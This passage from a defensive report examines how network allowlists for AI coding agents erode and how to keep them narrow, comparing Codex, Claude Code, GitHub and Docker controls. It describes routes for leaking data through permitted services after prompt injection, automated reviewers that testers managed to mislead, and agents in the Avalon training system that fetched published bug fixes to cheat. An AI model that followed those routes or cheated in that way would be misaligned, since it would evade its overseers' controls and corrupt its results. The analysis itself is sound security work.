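These cases are therefore weak evidence that impatient users gradually weaken agents' allowlists, but better evidence that a list can be unsafe before anyone adds an exception, and that an entry needs another review when the agent using it gains access to new data.

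### What a leaky list still stops

Security researchers mostly publish attacks that succeed, so we can't infer from these disclosures how often allowlists fail or how many attacks they stop. The disclosures also describe demonstrations rather than thefts by criminals. Noma and PromptArmor sell products that address the problem, although fixes and acknowledgements from the affected vendors support several of their findings.

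An allowlist with a few bad entries still blocks most of the internet. Malware that contacts a server its operators control, as the SolarWinds code did, cannot connect unless the list permits that server. An attacker who switches to a permitted service usually needs an account there, which the service's owner may be able to trace or close.

This helps less against an attacker who designs a prompt injection for a particular product. Several vendors publish their preset allowlists, so the attacker can choose a destination in advance, and the same choice will work against every customer who keeps the default. A permitted service can also give access to sites that aren't on the list. Agents reached unlisted sites this way in an evaluation that *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (Lütje, 2026) reconstructs from public records.

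Logs of refused connections are another reason to keep an imperfect list. If an agent that normally contacts three hosts tries a dozen others, someone may notice the refusals before any data leaves. They could be hard to spot, though, because agents in the Boundary-Bench experiment produced thousands of refusals while doing legitimate work.

Permitted connections leave less useful records. A firewall that reads only host names can log a connection to docs.google.com and the amount of data sent, but not which form or document received it. After a theft, the log may show when a large set of files left, but sending a stolen password would look like any other request because it is so small.

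## What keeps an allowlist narrow

### Removing entries nobody needs

Firewall teams have four common ways of getting old entries deleted, and each catches a different kind of entry.

| Measure | What leads to removal | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The date passes and nobody renews the entry | Temporary needs, including exempt machines | Entries that people renew out of habit |
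| Named owner | The owner reports that the need has ended | Entries for tools that a team has dropped | Entries whose owner has left or forgotten them |
| Recertification | A reviewer declines to confirm the entry | Any fault the reviewer looks for | Anything the reviewer approves without checking |
| Usage-based removal | Logs show no traffic for a set period | Entries that nothing uses | Broad entries that carry a little traffic |

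An entry with an expiry date closes unless someone asks to keep it. The finance team had no reason to tell anyone that it had stopped using its reporting tool. If the approver had limited the entry to a year, it would have closed when nobody asked for an extension. However, most entries may still be needed when they expire. If 95 out of 100 are, approvers must process 95 renewals to remove five entries, and they will probably stop reading the requests closely.

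Recertification depends on finding someone who knows what an entry is for. According to AlgoSec, reviewers used to rely on a comment field in each firewall rule, which whoever wrote the rule might have left empty. AlgoSec's newer software groups permitted connections by application and sends each application's owner a single recertification task. The owner is more likely than a firewall administrator to know whether anyone still uses the application. But she would have to deal with complaints if it stopped working, so she has a reason to confirm every connection.

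AlgoSec, a vendor, says its method is 15 times faster than auditing rule by rule. That doesn't show that the policies became any narrower, since a reviewer could also save time by approving entries without reading them.

Ruvi Kitov, chief executive of the firewall software company Tufin, recommends a review at least once a year but says many companies don't manage it. AlgoSec says security teams put off clean-ups because deleting a rule might cause an outage. Both companies sell tools for this work, but FERC's auditors found a similar failure at the utility whose contractor never did the review.

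*Rethinking User Access Certifications*, published by the auditors' association ISACA, argues that periodic reviews are most valuable where staff grant and remove access by hand. Where software does both, a review may not be worth the effort. The article is about user accounts, but the same should apply to firewalls. If uninstalling a tool automatically deleted its allowlist entries, reviewers would find little to remove.

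Usage-based removal needs the least judgement. The firewall counts connections under each rule, and an administrator disables any rule that has had none for, say, 90 days. She can restore it if someone complains. A 90-day window would wrongly disable a rule needed only for an annual job. It would also keep all of *.amazonaws.com open if one program used one storage folder every day, even if nobody needed the rest. The firewall's logs could help her replace the wildcard with the host names that programs contact.

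These methods are less effective against permitted domains that change owners, because a reviewer has to look up who currently controls each domain. Usage-based removal might have removed Salesforce's expired domain from the allowlist if legitimate traffic to it had stopped.

### How often reviewers say no

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove that they approve carelessly, since most prompts probably concern safe commands.

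Hyrax gives a second-hand account of a more revealing test, in which human testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 known dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier blocked 937. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic had an interest in this comparison because it was making the classifier the default in place of manual approval on several plans, but the decline within a session is what we'd expect from tired reviewers.

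Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting work. People may therefore read a substantial document carefully but click through a series of small requests. If firewall reviewers behave the same way, an owner might check one summary of an application's connections more carefully than 80 separate rules, but she might also approve all 80 at once.

### Needing fewer exceptions

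An internal package mirror is a server where a company keeps copies of the software packages its developers use. Agents install packages from the mirror, so their allowlist doesn't need to include npm or any other public registry, or a new entry for each new package. The mirror still has to reach the registries, but it is one machine with a fixed job. It protects less if it automatically fetches whatever an agent requests. In the Go programming language, for example, a package's name can include the web address of its code, so a request for an invented package could carry a password to an attacker's server.

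Companies can also give each job its own list, as GitHub Agentic Workflows does for AI agents that run as automated jobs. A workflow starts with access to basic infrastructure such as certificate services and Ubuntu's package servers, according to GitHub's *Network Permissions*. Its developer can then add named groups of domains, called ecosystems, such as "python" or "node". A Python job therefore doesn't get access to JavaScript's registries just because another team needs them. The list is also part of the workflow's configuration, so deleting the workflow deletes its exceptions.

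An ecosystem is still a preset that GitHub maintains, and GitHub recommends ecosystems over individual domains. This makes separate lists much easier to write, but a job that needs one Python host gets the whole group. The "containers" group includes Docker Hub, where outsiders can publish. GitHub also removes links to unlisted domains from the text that an agent publishes, so a domain that a developer adds for downloads can then appear in those links too.

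GitHub's *Network Configuration Guide* advises developers to start with a minimal list and add ecosystems after the firewall blocks something. In GitHub's example log, three blocked requests to registry.npmjs.org appear beside the suggestion "Add `node` ecosystem". A developer can fix the job in seconds without working out which package needed the host, or whether the job needed it at all. If an attacker's instructions had led the agent to try publishing stolen data on npm, the log would presumably have shown the same suggestion. GitHub could offset these additions by also listing the ecosystems that a workflow hasn't used for several runs.

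Docker's *Local policy* describes similar controls for sandboxes on a developer's machine. A developer can write rules for one sandbox or for all. But kits, which are add-ons that include Docker's built-in agents, can add their own rules. These apply even under the "Locked Down" preset, so a sandbox using that preset may still be able to reach several destinations.

### Open during setup, closed during work

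Many exceptions exist only because a job has to download software before it starts. *Avalon-M1*, the system for training AI agents, gave each sandbox a broad policy during setup and switched it to a narrower one before the agent's first command. The switch also closed every connection opened under the broad policy, so programs couldn't keep using those connections.

Codex's cloud version also separates a setup phase with open network access from the agent's work. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that passwords and keys configured for the environment are available only during setup, so an attacker who later misleads the agent can't make it send them anywhere. Separate phases work best when a developer knows in advance what a job needs. An agent that discovers a missing package halfway through will still fail or ask for an exception.

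The Avalon researchers narrowed access because their agents were cheating. They had removed the later history from copies of code repositories so that agents couldn't look up a bug's published fix. But in one later audit, 24 of 66 sessions on one set of tasks fetched the repository or the fix from GitHub. Those sessions had an average score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others.

Setup needed to clone repositories and install software, so the researchers couldn't turn the network off. They wrote an ordered list of rules for each sandbox, followed by presets for common registries, and refused everything else. Even a registry could leak an answer. Go's public module service, for example, offered later versions of the code that agents were supposed to repair, so the researchers blocked the relevant packages before permitting the rest of the service. They could also record what a new policy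 would refuse without enforcing it.

The paper's appendix on these fixes doesn't give a comparable count of cheating under the new policies, so we can't tell how well they worked. But the researchers had a reason to keep the list narrow that most firewall administrators lack, because an overly broad list spoiled their training results. They audited those results every one to three days.

### Making each entry cover less

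An administrator can keep a destination on the list but limit what programs do there. OpenAI's *codex-network-proxy* (2026) describes network software for Codex with a "limited" mode that permits only read requests and a default "full" mode. Limited mode can check the method of an encrypted request only if the proxy decrypts it. One passage says that the proxy otherwise blocks encrypted connections, but another says that the method limit doesn't apply to them, so an administrator should test limited mode before relying on it. Read-only access wouldn't stop a leak like Superhuman's through Google Forms.

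Path limits are better suited to shared destinations. GitHub lets a workflow permit only addresses that begin with https://github.com/githubnext/, so the agent can't reach other accounts through github.com. This also requires decryption, which is off by default. But GitHub's other example, https://api.github.com/repos/*/issues, seems to cover the issues of every repository, including a stranger's. An agent with permission to post could leave data there unless another rule limited its HTTP methods. Docker's rules can match a request's method, path and query parameters.

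Vendors also interpret the same entry differently. In OpenAI's rules for Codex, example.com permits only that exact host, and *.example.com permits its subdomains but not example.com itself. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, example.com also permits every subdomain. A company that copied its Codex list into GitHub Agentic Workflows would therefore allow more hosts than it did in Codex.

Claude Code running on a user's own machine can hide access keys from the agent's commands, much as Anthropic's cloud version does. But if the user doesn't name the hosts that should receive a key, Claude Code inserts the key into requests to every host on the allowlist.

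### Locks on users' additions

An administrator's allowlist limits access only if users can't add to it. By default, OpenAI's Codex combines the administrator's domains with each user's own, and a request for any other domain can go through an approval process. If the administrator turns on managed_allowed_domains_only, Codex ignores users' additions and blocks any domain not on the administrator's list, without an approval process.

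Claude Code has an equivalent setting, allowManagedDomainsOnly. Without this lock, a user who sees a request for a new host can choose "Yes", which lasts for the session, or "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves a permanent rule. Claude Code normally saves that rule for the current project. But if the administrator has made the sandbox mandatory in certain ways, it saves the rule in the user's general settings, where it applies to every project. Making the sandbox mandatory can therefore extend an exception to more projects unless the administrator also locks the domain list.

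The locks have gaps.

- Claude Code's sandbox covers commands but not its web-fetching tool, which follows separate rules. It is also off by default, so an administrator has to require it.
- Codex downloads its cloud-managed restrictions when a user signs in. If the download fails and there is no valid saved copy, Codex continues without those restrictions, according to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*.
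- Claude Code can instead refuse to start when it can't fetch fresh settings, but the administrator has to turn this on, as PromptArmor's *Complete Settings File Builder for Admins* explains.

OpenAI also recommends regular comparisons between users' settings and the managed policy to catch drift.

A lock stops a developer from widening the list with a click, but a developer who needs another domain will then ask an administrator. The administrator has the same incentives as any firewall approver and may add the domain for everyone. Codex administrators can reduce this problem by giving different groups of users different policies. A lock also can't stop a developer from running a blocked command in an ordinary terminal.

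### How OpenAI restricts its own agents

In May 2026, OpenAI published a sample of its internal Codex configuration. The sample allows two entries, login.microsoftonline.com and *.openai.com, and blocks pastebin.com, a site for sharing text. It also limits web searches to OpenAI's stored index. OpenAI says its policy allows expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar domains, so its real list may well be longer.

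Explicitly blocking pastebin.com is useful even though the site isn't on the allowlist, because Codex refuses a blocked domain outright, whereas a request for an unlisted one can still be approved. The *.openai.com entry is harder to judge. It covers OpenAI's API, which serves outside customers and so might have the same weakness that Rehberger found in Anthropic's. That depends on whether OpenAI checks which account receives the data, which the sample doesn't show.

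The two entries also don't cover all of Codex's traffic. OpenAI lets some common commands run outside the sandbox without approval, including ones that read pull requests on GitHub or inspect a Kubernetes cluster. The sample limits these commands fairly tightly. For example, it lets the GitHub tool view and list pull requests but not create them.

Staff have written much broader rules for themselves. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's internal users allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox. Since a Python program can do almost anything, this rule nearly removes the sandbox. One user had permanently allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with no sandbox or approvals.

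This is some of the most direct evidence that users of coding agents widen their permissions to avoid interruptions. The rules apply to commands rather than domains, but they can widen network access more than a new allowlist entry would. The researchers don't say how large the minority is or how long those users had used Codex, so we can't calculate a rate of erosion. OpenAI's staff also know the product unusually well, which may make them more likely to find such shortcuts.

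### What automatic approval changes

OpenAI now sends many of these requests to Auto-review. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewing agent sees the conversation and the relevant tool results, but not Codex's hidden reasoning. If it refuses a request, it gives a reason and tells Codex to find a safer method or ask the user. Codex stops its current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews.

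Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Under manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone. The 720 include every kind of boundary-crossing action, not just network requests.

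Auto-review helps keep allowlists narrow because a developer who is interrupted three times instead of 720 has much less reason to turn off the sandbox or write a rule covering every Python command. Each approval also covers only one action. Similarly, in Anthropic's auto mode, Claude lists the extra hosts a command needs, and an approved list lasts only until that command finishes.

But the length of the allowlist then reveals much less about where the agent can go. Suppose Codex contacts 300 unlisted domains in a month and the reviewer approves 297 of them. The list still has two entries, and an auditor who reads only the configuration will conclude that access is narrow. Exceptions can also build up in the reviewer's instructions. OpenAI lets companies name trusted destinations there, and its example lists an organisation's GitHub account, a package server and internal build systems. Administrators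 could keep adding destinations, as they would to an allowlist.

Trębacz and colleagues found that, in a sample of requests from March 2026, the reviewer approved 99.1% of those that users had approved. They reasonably treat this as a measure of usability. But they also warn that users approve commands they don't fully understand, so the reviewer's agreement with those users is weak evidence of safety and doesn't show whether it is too lenient.

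Their safety tests are more informative. On artificial examples, the reviewer refused 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. It refused 90.3% of cases in which the agent went too far without an attacker's influence, including unintended data transfers. Human and automated testers also found ways to mislead it. These results are much better than those Hyrax reports for human reviewers, but the tests used different cases, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

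Reviews can also create a new reason to widen the list, because each one costs money. In *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a customer complains that Auto-review accounts for far more turns than the models their company had chosen. OpenAI advises customers with too many routine reviews to adjust the sandbox with narrow rules instead of teaching the reviewer to approve those requests. A company trying to cut its bill could still choose broad rules, which OpenAI warns "often erase the very boundary" that Auto-review is supposed to protect.

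OpenAI could test whether automatic approval reduces the pressure or hides it by comparing how many staff turned off the sandbox or kept broad Python rules before and after Auto-review arrived. A fall in both would be good evidence that the pressure had eased. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review accounts for most internal use of Codex's desktop application, measured in tokens, but this doesn't show whether those users previously approved requests by hand or ran Codex without restrictions.

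OpenAI would also need to count the unlisted destinations that Codex reaches after approval. Its network software can record the host, the decision and whether an approval overrode the allowlist, so much of the data may already exist. If the number of unlisted destinations per task rose over several months while the written list stayed the same, Auto-review's approvals could be eroding the allowlist, or staff could be giving Codex more varied work. To find out which, careful reviewers should examine a random sample of the approved requests, with some known dangerous ones mixed in. They would also need the session records, because the logs leave out full web addresses.
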